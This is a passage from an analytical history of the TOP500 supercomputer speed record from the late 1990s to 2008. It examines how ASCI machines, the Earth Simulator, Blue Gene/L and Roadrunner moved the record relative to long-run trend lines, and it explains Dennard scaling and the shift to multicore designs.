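The schedule called for a new record in late 1998, and Blue Pacific and Blue Mountain arrived on time, each with a peak speed well above ASCI Red's. But Blue Mountain's Linpack score on the November 1998 list was only 0.69 teraflops. That run may have used only a third of the machine, because a separate 2,048-processor system at Los Alamos has exactly the same score on the June 1999 list. Blue Mountain's score on that list, with all 6,144 processors, is 1.608 teraflops. If Los Alamos had submitted the higher score in November, the record would have stood still for 12 months instead of 19.

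ASCI Red kept first place in June 1999 only because Sandia had upgraded it. The new chips ran at 333 megahertz instead of 200, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in peak speed from 1.83 to 3.15 teraflops. Measured speed rose less, to 2.121 teraflops. According to Sandia's *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, the upgrade came just as the machine seemed about to lose its lead. Without the upgrade, Blue Mountain would have raised the record by a factor of 1.2. Sandia could not order a larger model of the same design because Intel's supercomputer division had closed. A Sandia official told Data Center Dynamics, in *After the storm the supercomputer that saved Cray*, that the laboratory learned from this to insist that its next supplier also sell the design commercially.

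The next large step was ASCI White. Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004* (1998) reported that the Energy Department had ordered a 10-teraflop machine from IBM for 2000, in place of the 3 teraflops in an earlier plan. Under Messina's timetable, it was due to be operating in June 2000. But ASCI Red still led that month's list with 2.38 teraflops, according to GCN's *Energy holds supercomputing high ground* (2000), and ASCI White didn't appear until November, with 4.938. If it had reached that speed in time for the June list, the record would have been 45 percent above the fitted line instead of 30 percent below it. Whether a pause was visible in 2000 therefore depended on a few months' difference in when one computer was ready.

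Removing ASCI's machines from the list gives a rough estimate of the programme's effect. Without them, the record would have risen from CP-PACS's 368 gigaflops in November 1996 to the T3E's 891 in June 1999, growing by a factor of 1.41 a year instead of 1.97. This probably overstates the effect, because Intel, IBM and SGI might have sold large machines to someone else if ASCI had not existed, but no other customer at the time was ordering computers of that size.

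### Growth in the rest of the list

The field kept advancing during the two flat stretches, as the speed of the slowest machine on the list shows. Strohmaier and colleagues give that speed as 1.1 gigaflops in November 1994 and 3.3 in June 1996, a threefold rise, while the record rose by a factor of 1.3. From November 1997 to June 1999 it rose from 9.5 to 24.7 gigaflops, a factor of 2.6, while the record rose by a factor of 1.6. Machines dropped off the list as quickly as usual. About 500 became too slow to qualify in each period, as many as the whole list holds.

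Strohmaier and colleagues also fitted growth rates to the lists from 1993 to 1999. The speed of the 500th machine doubled every year, while the speeds of the first and tenth machines and the total for all 500 grew by the usual factor of about 1.8 a year. The speed of the hundredth machine grew more slowly than the others, which they took as a sign that fewer centres could afford very large systems.

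They then split the growth in total speed into two parts, growth in the number of processors on the list and growth in the average speed per processor. The number of processors grew by a factor of 1.30 a year and the average speed by 1.40, which multiply to 1.82. They left out one class of machine whose huge numbers of very weak processors would have distorted both figures.

The factor of 1.40 was lower than the 1.58 they expected from their version of Moore's law. They suggested that buyers were replacing powerful vector processors with weaker microprocessors, which lowered the average even as each kind of chip improved. The difference between the processors of the Numerical Wind Tunnel and ASCI Red fits this explanation. If it is right, the slow growth per processor was temporary and would end once few vector machines remained.

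ASCI's machines had much less influence on the TOP500 list's total performance than on the speed record. In June 2001 the list added up to 108.8 teraflops, according to ESJ's *IBM Continues Supercomputing Dominance* (2001), and ASCI White supplied less than 7 percent of that. Strohmaier's *TOP500 List’s Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World’s Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture* gives the three ASCI laboratories an average combined share of 11 percent over the 21 lists to June 2003, about as much as the next seven centres combined. Yet the laboratories' machines held first place on all ten lists from June 1997 to November 2001.

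## 2002 to 2004: the Earth Simulator

In June 2002, TOP500 (2002) ranked Japan's Earth Simulator first with 35.86 teraflops, 4.96 times the speed of ASCI White. The Earth Simulator led five lists in a row, through June 2004.

The flat stretch ended in late September 2004, when a prototype of IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the Earth Simulator. TOP500's *November 2004* (2004) ranks Blue Gene/L first with 70.72 teraflops and Columbia, a new machine at NASA's Ames Research Center, second with 51.87. The record had stayed at 35.86 teraflops until that autumn, and Blue Gene/L raised it to 280.6 during 2005, so there was no plateau near 50 teraflops from 2002 to 2005.

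### The machine

The Japanese government started the Earth Simulator project in 1997 to improve predictions of climate change and to study earthquakes. Its director was Hajime Miyoshi, who had also worked on the Numerical Wind Tunnel. *The Earth Simulator System* (Habata, Yokokawa and Kitawaki, 2003) describes the goal as a computer at least 1,000 times as powerful as the fastest one available when the project began. The finished machine was about 34 times as fast on Linpack as ASCI Red had been in June 1997, so the goal presumably referred to climate models. Construction began in October 1999, and the machine went into operation at the end of February 2002.

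NEC built the Earth Simulator from 640 nodes, each with eight vector processors sharing 16 gigabytes of memory. Each processor had a peak speed of 8 gigaflops, so the whole machine had a peak of 640 × 8 × 8 = 40,960 gigaflops, or about 41 teraflops. The computer covered an area of 41 by 40 metres.

The Earth Simulator reached 87.5 percent of its peak speed on Linpack, compared with 59 percent for ASCI White. Linpack involves many long rows of numbers, which suit vector processors. The Earth Simulator also had fewer processors to coordinate, 5,120 against ASCI White's 8,192. Its nodes exchanged data through a crossbar, a switch with a direct path between every two nodes, so traffic between one pair did not delay traffic between another. When the builders increased the number of processors from 1,024 to 5,120, Linpack speed rose in proportion and efficiency stayed above 85 percent.

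This efficiency made the jump in the record larger. The Earth Simulator's peak speed was 3.3 times ASCI White's, and it ran closer to its peak, which raised the record by another factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounted for about a quarter of the jump.

The machine also did well on real programs, which often depend more on memory than Linpack does. Each processor could fetch one 64-bit number from memory for every two operations. On a model of the global atmosphere, the full machine sustained 26.58 teraflops, or 65 percent of its peak. Horst Simon, who directed NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre in California, cites an earlier climate run in *Facts and Wishful Thinking about the Future of Supercomputing* (Simon, 2002). That run reached 14.5 teraflops on half of the machine, 40 times the best American result. The Japanese and American results come from different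 climate programs, but the gap is still far larger than the fivefold difference on Linpack.

TOP500 puts the cost of the Earth Simulator at 60 billion yen. The head of an NEC subsidiary put it at $350 million to $400 million, according to CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark*. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) estimates about $500 million, including the building. The hardware for ASCI White had cost $110 million, so the Earth Simulator cost 3.2 to 4.5 times as much for 3.3 times the peak speed. This comparison is somewhat unfair to NEC, because the Japanese figures include years of development. Even so, it suggests that Japan got so far ahead mainly by spending much more on a single computer. The United States spent more on supercomputing overall, as Strohmaier and colleagues point out, but did not put the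 money into one machine.

### How long the record should have stood

A trend that grows by a factor of g each year takes t = ln J / ln g years to catch up with a jump by a factor of J. For a jump of 4.96 and annual growth of 1.9, that is 1.602 / 0.642, or 2.5 years. The Earth Simulator held the record for 2.4 years, from June 2002 to November 2004. By this test, its successor arrived on time, and the flat stretch only offset the early jump.

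But the test assumes that ASCI White was still on the trend line when it lost the lead. If it was instead on the line a year earlier, when it reached its top speed, the expected wait shrinks to 1.5 years, so a new record was due around the end of 2003.

The table compares the record with two lines that cover many years of records and so depend less on ASCI White. One starts at the CM-5's 59.7 gigaflops in June 1993 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. The other extends the line fitted to the lists from June 1993 to November 2001, which grows by a factor of 1.75 a year. Both treat the lists as exactly half a year apart.

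| List | Record (teraflops) | Line from June 1993 at 1.9 a year | Record as a share of it | Fitted line at 1.75 a year | Record as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2001 | 7.2 | 14.0 | 52 percent | 7.9 | 91 percent |
| June 2002 | 35.9 | 19.3 | 186 percent | 10.5 | 342 percent |
| Nov 2002 | 35.9 | 26.6 | 135 percent | 13.9 | 258 percent |
| June 2003 | 35.9 | 36.6 | 98 percent | 18.4 | 195 percent |
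| Nov 2003 | 35.9 | 50.4 | 71 percent | 24.4 | 147 percent |
| June 2004 | 35.9 | 69.5 | 52 percent | 32.3 | 111 percent |
| Nov 2004 | 70.7 | 95.9 | 74 percent | 42.7 | 166 percent |
| June 2005 | 136.8 | 132.1 | 104 percent | 56.6 | 242 percent |

Against a trend of 1.9-fold growth a year, the Earth Simulator started about a year ahead. The trend caught up in mid-2003, and by June 2004 the record was about a year behind. Blue Gene/L closed the gap by June 2005. Against a trend of 1.75-fold growth a year, the record was ahead on every list from June 2002 onwards.

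The choice of growth factor therefore decides whether there was a pause. The factor of 1.9 fits the record from 1993 to 2014, so it relies partly on growth after 2004. The factor of 1.75 uses only lists published before the Earth Simulator appeared, but the slow years of the mid-1990s and the late arrival of ASCI White affect it. At the end of 2004, Strohmaier and colleagues put the growth of the top-ranked machine at about 1.8 a year. A line from the CM-5 at that rate reaches 38.4 teraflops in June 2004, which would put the record only 7 percent below the line.

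These results are compatible with no pause or with one that set growth back by about a year, and they show no sign of a lasting slowdown. Between November 2000, when ASCI White took the lead, and November 2004, when Blue Gene/L did, the record rose 14-fold, or by a factor of 1.95 a year, slightly faster than the usual trend.

### The rest of the list

Other supercomputers kept getting faster while the record stayed the same. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 222 teraflops in June 2002 to 293 teraflops that November (TOP500, 2002), passed 500 teraflops a year later (TOP500, 2003), and reached 1,127 teraflops in November 2004 (TOP500).

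| List | Total (teraflops) | Slowest machine (gigaflops) | Machines above 1 teraflop | Record holder's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | 222 | 134 | 23 | 16 percent |
| Nov 2002 | 293 | 196 | 47 | 12 percent |
| June 2003 | 375 | 245 | 59 | 10 percent |
| Nov 2003 | 528 | 403 | 131 | 7 percent |
| June 2004 | 813 | 624 | 242 | 4 percent |
| Nov 2004 | 1,127 | 851 | 398 | 6 percent |

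From June 2002 to June 2004, the combined speed of the machines on the TOP500 list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, even though the Earth Simulator added nothing to the growth. Excluding the Earth Simulator, it grew by a factor of 2.04 a year. The speed of the slowest machine grew by a factor of 2.16 a year. TOP500 reported that by June 2005 the slowest machine was about as fast as all 500 machines on the first list combined.

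Much of this growth came from clusters, groups of ordinary servers or PCs joined by a network. The list had 93 of them in November 2002 and 296 two years later. Systems with Intel processors increased from 56 to 320 over the same period. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that clusters offered about ten times as much speed for the money on programs that needed little communication between processors. They also credit Intel's Pentium 4, which had faster access to memory than earlier Intel chips and handled 64-bit arithmetic better.

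The list's total speed also gives a rough idea of when a new record was due. In November 2001 the total was 134.4 teraflops, according to KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002). ASCI White supplied 5.4 percent of that. The Earth Simulator's share was three times as large at first, but it dropped below 5.4 percent in early 2004. If 5.4 percent was a normal share for a leading machine, the next record came more than half a year late. The National Research Council used a similar measure, the spread of speeds on the list, and found that it rose sharply when the Earth Simulator arrived and had returned to its earlier level by 2004.

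The Earth Simulator's lead, however, hid slow improvement in the largest American machines. ASCI White had reached 7.226 teraflops by June 2001. In November 2003 the second-fastest machine, ASCI Q at Los Alamos, had 13.88. Without the Earth Simulator, the record would have grown by a factor of only 1.31 a year between those dates and ended 43 percent below the fitted line.

### Why no machine overtook it sooner

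ASCI Q explains much of that slow period. The Energy Department ordered the machine from Compaq in August 2000, with a planned peak of 30 teraflops and a price of nearly $200 million, according to the announcement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *DOE Supercomputing & Test Simulation Programme* (2000). Route Fifty's *Compaq to build 30-TFLOPS supercomputer for Energy* (2000) reported that it would have 12,000 processors. ASCI's timetable at the time called for 30 teraflops in 2001.

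In November 2002 ASCI Q appeared on the list as two separate machines, each with 4,096 processors and a measured speed of 7.73 teraflops. By June 2003 Los Alamos had joined them into one system with a peak of 20.48 teraflops. *The ASCI Q System at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Morrison, 2003) reports that no further expansion was then planned. ASCI Q also ran real programs more slowly than expected until Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin found the cause, which they describe in *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (2003).

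ASCI Q reached 68 percent of its peak on Linpack, so the full 30-teraflop version would have measured about 20 teraflops, still less than the Earth Simulator. But if that version had arrived on time, the Earth Simulator would have raised the record by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 4.96. At a growth factor of 1.9 a year, the trend would have caught up in less than a year, and a wait until November 2004 would have looked like a clear pause. The flat stretch therefore seems normal in the simple test partly because ASCI Q was late and smaller than planned.

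The weapons laboratories had ordered nothing that was due to overtake the Earth Simulator before 2005. *ASCI Requirements* (2003), a September review of the laboratories' computing needs, listed Sandia's Red Storm as the next purchase. Red Storm reached only 15.25 teraflops in an early test for the June 2005 list. The machines that could win back the lead were ASCI Purple and Blue Gene/L. According to MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing Resurrected* (2003), the Energy Department ordered both from IBM in November 2002 under a separate three-year contract worth $267 million. IBM was to make them two to nine times as fast as the Earth Simulator and finish the project in 2005. Blue Gene/L took the record before then because IBM ran Linpack on the first quarter of the machine while still assembling it at its own plant.

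Even without Blue Gene/L, NASA's Columbia would have raised the record in November 2004. According to SpaceRef's *NASA's SGI Altix Supercomputer Ranked Among the Best on Official List* (2004), Columbia consisted of 20 SGI Altix systems with a total of 10,240 Intel Itanium 2 processors, each with a peak of 6 gigaflops. NASA used 10,160 of them for the Linpack run and reached 85 percent of their combined peak, almost the same efficiency as the Earth Simulator. Two machines of quite different designs passed the Earth Simulator on the same list, so its lead would have ended even if one of them had been delivered late.

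IBM said an American company could have built a faster machine earlier. Simon quotes a paper that IBM circulated in Washington in July 2002, in which the company promised a machine within 12 to 18 months that would sustain 25 to 50 teraflops on climate programs. Simon's staff at NERSC disagreed, estimating that a system of 512 IBM nodes would have trouble sustaining 5 teraflops without extensive tuning and might reach 10 with it. Reaching 20 or more would take "miracles" of tuning or, more likely, a much larger machine, which they expected to cost at least $200 million. Nobody ordered the machine, so IBM never had to prove its claim. NERSC had a stake in the dispute, since Simon was arguing for new government investment in computer design.

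Cray did have a suitable design, the X1, which went on sale in late 2002 and was the only vector supercomputer still in production in the United States. According to MIT Technology Review, Cray said the largest possible version would be almost 50 percent faster than the Earth Simulator, but no customer bought one anywhere near that size. The largest X1 on the November 2003 list had 252 processors and reached 2.93 teraflops. Matching the Earth Simulator would have taken about twelve of these machines, even if linking them caused no loss of performance.

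Money and purchasing policy mattered at least as much as technology. Since the early 1990s, the US government had favoured large machines built from standard processors, and research on other designs had shrunk. Simon counted only a handful of relevant projects at American universities in 2002, compared with about 50 in 1992. American laboratories also could not easily buy from NEC. According to the National Research Council, an antidumping case brought with government support in the mid-1990s kept Japanese supercomputer makers out of the US market until 2003.

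### The American reaction

The New York Times reported the Earth Simulator's speed in April 2002, in a story that the Taipei Times (2002) reprinted. The story compared the American alarm to the reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's editors, told the newspaper, "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands." Several American computer scientists said their country had grown complacent about research and spending. *Success Of Japan's Earth Simulator To Spur Big Changes* (Nance, 2002) reported that by September, federal officials expected the machine to change the direction of American supercomputing.

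MIT Technology Review reported that some computer makers dismissed the Earth Simulator as old technology, too specialized or a publicity stunt. An IBM vice president said his company could build something just as fast if someone gave it $400 million for a single computer. Gordon Bell, a computer designer, offered to bet $1,000 that IBM could not match the Earth Simulator's performance for that price within a year. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, some Japanese researchers resented the machine for taking money from other science.

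The US government responded slowly. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, first granted Cray, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Silicon Graphics and Sun $3 million each to work on new designs. The agency aimed to have a machine by 2009 that was easier to program and could sustain a petaflop on real programs. In May 2004 a federal task force published a plan to revive work on the largest computers. Congress then passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which became law on 30 November 2004.

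By then, Blue Gene/L and Columbia had passed the Earth Simulator. The plan and the law came too late to end the flat stretch, and neither led to the order for Blue Gene/L, which the Energy Department had placed in 2002 for its nuclear weapons work. Any effects they had would appear in later machines.

The National Research Council's 2005 report, which also grew out of this debate, accepted that policymakers might reasonably worry about the fastest computer being in Japan, but rejected the idea that the American industry was in trouble. American companies made 17 of the 20 fastest machines in the world, compared with 8 in 1994. In 2003 they had 88 percent of the market for systems designed for the largest problems, up from 70 percent in 2000. The council also doubted that trade barriers would help American manufacturers or users, given how well the manufacturers were already doing.

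### Should vector machines return?

Supporters of vector processors argued that buyers had judged standard processors by the wrong measure. Thomas Sterling of Caltech told MIT Technology Review that large systems of standard processors often sustained less than 5 percent of their peak performance on real programs, and sometimes only 1 percent. These systems were also hard to program, because scientists had to divide the work among thousands of processors and minimize communication between them. Jim Decker, a senior official in the Energy Department's Office of Science, pointed out that software generally costs more than hardware. He thought in hindsight that the United States would have done better to take a different path.

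Lenny Oliker's team at Berkeley Lab then tested the competing designs by running four scientific programs on the Earth Simulator and four machines in the United States. The programs covered astrophysics, fusion, plasma physics and materials science. Berkeley Lab (2004) reports that all four ran faster on the Earth Simulator than on any of the other machines. However, Oliker warned that performance drops quickly if even a small part of a program does not suit vector processors. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which had also limited the STAR-100 thirty years earlier. He concluded that scientists needed several kinds of machine.

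The National Research Council estimated that Linpack scores overstate the real performance of machines made from standard parts, relative to custom machines, by at least a factor of two. Halving the November 2004 scores of Columbia and Blue Gene/L would put them at 26 and 35.4 teraflops, both below the Earth Simulator's 35.86. This correction is probably too large for these two machines, because the council did not class either design as made entirely from standard parts. Still, the Earth Simulator may have kept its lead on programs that suited vector processors for longer than the list suggests.

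The main argument against vector machines was their price. Simon estimated in 2002 that they cost two to three times as much as standard machines. The council thought that most programs ran acceptably on cheap machines, while a small number of important ones, mostly for government users, needed expensive custom parts. The market for these parts was too small to support many manufacturers. Cray was the only American company still making vector machines, and customers hesitated to depend on one small supplier.

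In 2002, Simon wanted the government either to pay American companies to adapt standard processors for scientific work or to support American vector machines. He listed Blue Gene/L as a riskier choice that would require extensive changes to software, and he thought it unclear whether it would be useful for general scientific work. By August 2004 he was more optimistic about the race for first place, and in *The Fastest Computers in the World* (Simon, 2004) he rated the chances of another event like the Earth Simulator in 2005 as very good.

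Vector machines did not make a broad comeback. Tech Monitor counted 21 of them on the November 2004 list, including the Earth Simulator, which supplied more than half of their combined speed. The other 20 totaled 32.8 teraflops, less than 3 percent of the list's total. Blue Gene/L had taken the lead with very large numbers of slower, low-power processors.

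## 2004 to 2008: Blue Gene/L and the end of rising clock speeds

IBM's Blue Gene/L took the record from the Earth Simulator in November 2004 and led seven lists in a row. Each of its processors had about a third of the peak speed of an Earth Simulator processor, but by late 2005 it had 131,072 of them. While it led, the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising after decades of rapid growth. The record still rose 13-fold between June 2004 and November 2007, although it did not change for two of those years.

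### Slow processors, densely packed

Blue Gene/L's designers started from the heat that a cabinet of electronics gives off. Gara, Blumrich and colleagues, in *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, write the speed of a rack as a product:

speed per rack = speed per watt × watts per rack.

Air cooling limits the second term to about 20 kilowatts, so a denser machine needs more speed per watt. The designers found that IBM's low-power PowerPC 440 processor delivered 2 to 10 times as much speed per watt as fast processors. IBM had developed it for use inside other equipment rather than in PCs or servers. The designers estimated that a 360-teraflop machine made of conventional fast processors would need more than 10 megawatts, as much power as 11,000 American homes use. Blue Gene/L used 1.4 megawatts at that size, according to TOP500.

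The processors ran at 700 megahertz, less than half the clock speed of the 1.5-gigahertz chips in NASA's Columbia. IBM doubled their arithmetic units so that each processor could finish four operations per cycle, for a peak of 2.8 gigaflops. Two processors shared a chip with the network controls and some fast memory. This chip and its main memory made up a node, with a peak of 5.6 gigaflops. A rack about the size of a refrigerator held 1,024 nodes and used 27.5 kilowatts. The 64 racks planned for the Livermore laboratory would have 65,536 nodes and a peak of 367 teraflops.

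Blue Gene/L's main network connected each node to six neighbours, which took fewer than 200,000 links. A crossbar like the Earth Simulator's, with a path between every two nodes, would have needed more than two billion paths. The nodes formed a torus, a 64 by 32 by 32 grid with links joining opposite faces. Because of these wrap-around links, a message needed at most 32 + 16 + 16 = 64 hops, which took at most 6.4 microseconds. This layout suits physical simulations, where each node handles one block of space and mostly needs data from the blocks next to it. Separate networks handled jobs that involved every node, such as adding up a total.

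Each Blue Gene/L node ran only a minimal operating system (Moreira and Salapura, 2007, *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer*). On a large machine, a background task that interrupts one processor also delays all the others waiting for its result. Petrini and colleagues had traced ASCI Q's disappointing speed to such interruptions.

The design gave each processor only 256 megabytes of memory, an eighth of what an Earth Simulator processor had. Strohmaier and colleagues reported considerable doubt about whether the machine would reach its promised speed and be usable for general work. Gara and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed it to suit every program. QBox, a Livermore program that simulates materials atom by atom, later sustained more than 200 teraflops, over half of the machine's peak. But Moreira and Salapura describe QBox as the fastest program on Blue Gene/L, so its speed is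 weak evidence of how fast typical programs ran.

According to EE Times' *IBM leverages SoC tech in supercomputer design* (2002), IBM was building a more conventional machine, ASCI Purple, under the same contract. Its planned peak was 100 teraflops, a little over a quarter of Blue Gene/L's.

### Growth by adding racks

A four-rack prototype with slower, 500-megahertz chips came fourth on the June 2004 list, with 11.68 teraflops. The TOP500's editors predicted that a Blue Gene machine would overtake the Earth Simulator in about a year, perhaps sooner, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing List Wears Blue Genes*, and one did so in five months. The first eight racks with the final chip were running by August and were fast enough to beat the Earth Simulator. Tech Monitor reported that the part IBM tested used 216 kilowatts, compared with 6 megawatts for the Earth Simulator.

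IBM and Livermore then kept adding racks. The table combines TOP500 figures with rack counts from Moreira and Salapura and, for 2007, from eWeek.

| List | Racks | Processors | Measured speed (teraflops) | Share of peak | Measured speed per processor (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2004 | 16 | 32,768 | 70.72 | 77 percent | 2.16 |
| June 2005 | 32 | 65,536 | 136.8 | 75 percent | 2.09 |
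| Nov 2005 | 64 | 131,072 | 280.6 | 76 percent | 2.14 |
| Nov 2007 | 104 | 212,992 | 478.2 | 80 percent | 2.25 |

The record grew 6.8-fold in three years, or by a factor of 1.89 a year, almost exactly the long-run rate. The number of processors grew 6.5-fold, while their clock speed stayed at 700 megahertz and the performance of each rose only 4 percent.

### Dennard scaling

The makers of ordinary processors were meanwhile running into a limit on clock speed. The power a chip uses when it switches is roughly

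P = C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuits hold at a given voltage, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Each time a circuit switches on and off, it uses energy proportional to C × V², and the frequency sets how often this happens.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how these quantities change as transistors shrink, in a paper reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). If engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by 1.4, twice as many fit on the same area, and each has 0.7 times the capacitance and can switch 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 times its old value, the power per transistor is 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 times its old value, or about half. With twice as many transistors each using half the power, the chip runs faster but produces the same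 heat per area. This rule is called Dennard scaling.

| Change when dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 | Voltage also falls | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, voltage can no longer fall, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation of chips if designers keep raising the frequency. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) derive the same result in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* and call it a severe cooling challenge.

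Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor switches on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold, but a little current flows even when it is off. A chip with a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast, and leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a hot chip, according to Dennard and colleagues, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raises leakage about tenfold. This sensitivity depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking transistors does not reduce it. By the time supply voltages had fallen to between 1 and 1.2 volts, leakage used a significant part of a fast chip's power. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have increased the total power needed for a given speed.

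Chips had never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in line with transistor size. Designers also reorganized processors to do less work in each clock cycle, so frequency doubled with each generation instead of rising 1.4-fold. Power per area rose 30-fold as a result. Chips were therefore already hot when voltage levelled off in the early 2000s, which left designers little room to keep raising the frequency. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2005.

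Moore's law continued because transistors kept shrinking. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the number of transistors could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, since the chips would have melted. But after 2005, designers could add transistors if they stopped raising the frequency and saved power in other ways, such as switching off idle parts of the chip.

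The limit did not surprise specialists. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard had noted it in his 1974 paper. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an internet forum, engineers understood the problem well before it became critical but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around it. A forecaster in the 1990s could therefore have known about the limit without knowing how it would affect supercomputers.

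### Why two slow cores can beat a fast one

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Suppose a single core runs at 3 gigahertz and 1.2 volts and uses 80 watts. Within its normal range, a core's highest frequency is roughly proportional to its voltage, so its power is roughly proportional to the cube of its frequency. If the designers lower the frequency and voltage by 20.6 percent, to 2.38 gigahertz and 0.95 volts, power falls by a factor of 0.794³ = 0.50, to 40 watts. Two of these slower cores use the same 80 watts as the original, and together they can do 2 × 0.794 = 1.59 times as much work.

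All of this gain comes from the lower voltage. At a constant 1.2 volts, each core would have to run at half the original frequency to use 40 watts, and the pair would do no more work than the single core. Designers cannot keep adding cores and lowering the voltage indefinitely. As the supply voltage approaches the threshold voltage, speed falls faster than voltage, and every added core leaks current.

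The program must also be able to use both cores. If it can split a fraction p of its work equally between them, Amdahl's law gives a new running time of (1 − p/2) / 0.794 times the old one. A program that can split 90 percent of its work runs 1.44 times as fast, but one that can split less than 41 percent runs more slowly.

Most desktop programs of the time used only one core, but supercomputer users had been dividing their programs among thousands of processors since the 1990s. Gara and colleagues argued that in programs already running on the largest machines, the work that could not be divided must be less than a thousandth of the total. If it were a thousandth, the program could run at most 1,000 times faster than on one processor, however many processors the machine had. A program therefore needed almost no indivisible work to use all of Blue Gene/L well.

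The record could quadruple between November 2004 and November 2005, just as clock speeds levelled off, because a supercomputer's speed also depends on how many processors it has. The new limit directly affected only the speed of each processor. The Energy Department had ordered Blue Gene/L in 2002, so the machine was not a response to the halt in clock speeds. But its designers faced the same shortage of power and cooling, and they found a solution that other designers soon needed.

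Power still limited performance as machines added processors. When Blue Gene/L doubled in size in 2005, its power use also doubled, from 716 to 1,433 kilowatts. Gara and colleagues warned that the power efficiency of chips was improving much more slowly than before, so future gains would have to come from better designs. Dennard and colleagues were more optimistic, projecting that two more generations would allow four times as many cores per chip, each 32 percent faster, for the same total power. That would be a 5.3-fold gain, compared with eightfold under ideal Dennard scaling, and it depended on engineers solving several manufacturing problems.

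### The record stands still again, 2005 to 2007

The record stayed at 280.6 teraflops on four lists, from November 2005 to June 2007. The table compares it with a line that starts in June 1993 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, the same line used above for the Earth Simulator.

| List | Record (teraflops) | Line at 1.9 a year (teraflops) | Record as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2005 | 280.6 | 182 | 154 percent |
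| June 2006 | 280.6 | 251 | 112 percent |
| Nov 2006 | 280.6 | 346 | 81 percent |
| June 2007 | 280.6 | 477 | 59 percent |
| Nov 2007 | 478.2 | 658 | 73 percent |
| June 2008 | 1,026 | 906 | 113 percent |

Blue Gene/L began this stretch about eight months ahead of the line and ended it about ten months behind, compared with about a year behind for the Earth Simulator. In June 2007 the record was still about 60 percent above the slower fitted line, which grows by a factor of 1.75 a year. Whether there was a pause depends on the growth factor, as it did with the Earth Simulator.

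If there was a pause, the end of Dennard scaling did not cause it. In November 2007 Livermore raised the record 1.7-fold by adding 40 racks of the kind it had used since 2004. Gara and colleagues had written that the design could grow well beyond 65,536 nodes, so the laboratory could probably have done this a year or more earlier if it had been willing to pay. It had little competitive reason to hurry. According to TOP500, no other machine had passed 100 teraflops by November 2005, and observers already expected Blue Gene/L to keep its lead for several lists. Moreira and Salapura noted that the fastest machine of any other design was a quarter as fast as Blue Gene/L.

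Other machines were catching up, however. By June 2007 the tenth-fastest computer, an SGI system in Munich, reached 56.52 teraflops, well above the Earth Simulator's speed. TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title* reported that summer that manufacturers had already announced supercomputers up to 12 times as fast as Blue Gene/L. The announcements don't show that anyone had ordered these machines, but they suggest that the next rise in performance depended on buyers and deliveries rather than on an invention.

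### Roadrunner and the first petaflop

Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, passed a petaflop on Linpack on 26 May 2008, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. Its score of 1.026 petaflops was 2.1 times Blue Gene/L's and put the record back above the trend line.

Roadrunner combined two kinds of processor. *Entering the Petaflop Era*, by Barker, Davis and colleagues, lists 12,240 AMD Opteron cores, of a type common in servers, and 12,240 IBM PowerXCell 8i chips, with a total peak of 1.375 petaflops. The PowerXCell was an improved version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3 game console and served as an accelerator for the Opterons. It had one general-purpose core and eight simpler ones that did most of the arithmetic.

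An Opteron core at 1.8 gigahertz could finish two operations per cycle, so the machine's 12,240 Opteron cores had a combined peak of only 44 teraflops. The accelerators supplied about 97 percent of the machine's peak speed. Each PowerXCell had a peak of roughly 109 gigaflops, 19 times that of a Blue Gene/L chip. A general-purpose core uses much of its circuitry to predict and reorder instructions so that a single program runs quickly. An accelerator uses more of its area and power for arithmetic, but programmers have to decide which work to move to it and manage the flow of data. Before Roadrunner, a Tokyo Institute of Technology cluster with ClearSpeed accelerators had ranked 14th on the June 2007 list.

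After a small upgrade, Roadrunner reached 1.105 petaflops while drawing 2,483 kilowatts, according to TOP500. That is 445 megaflops per watt, compared with 196 for Blue Gene/L in 2005. The record had risen 3.9-fold in three years. On a logarithmic scale, about three-fifths of that rise came from greater efficiency and two-fifths from using more electricity.

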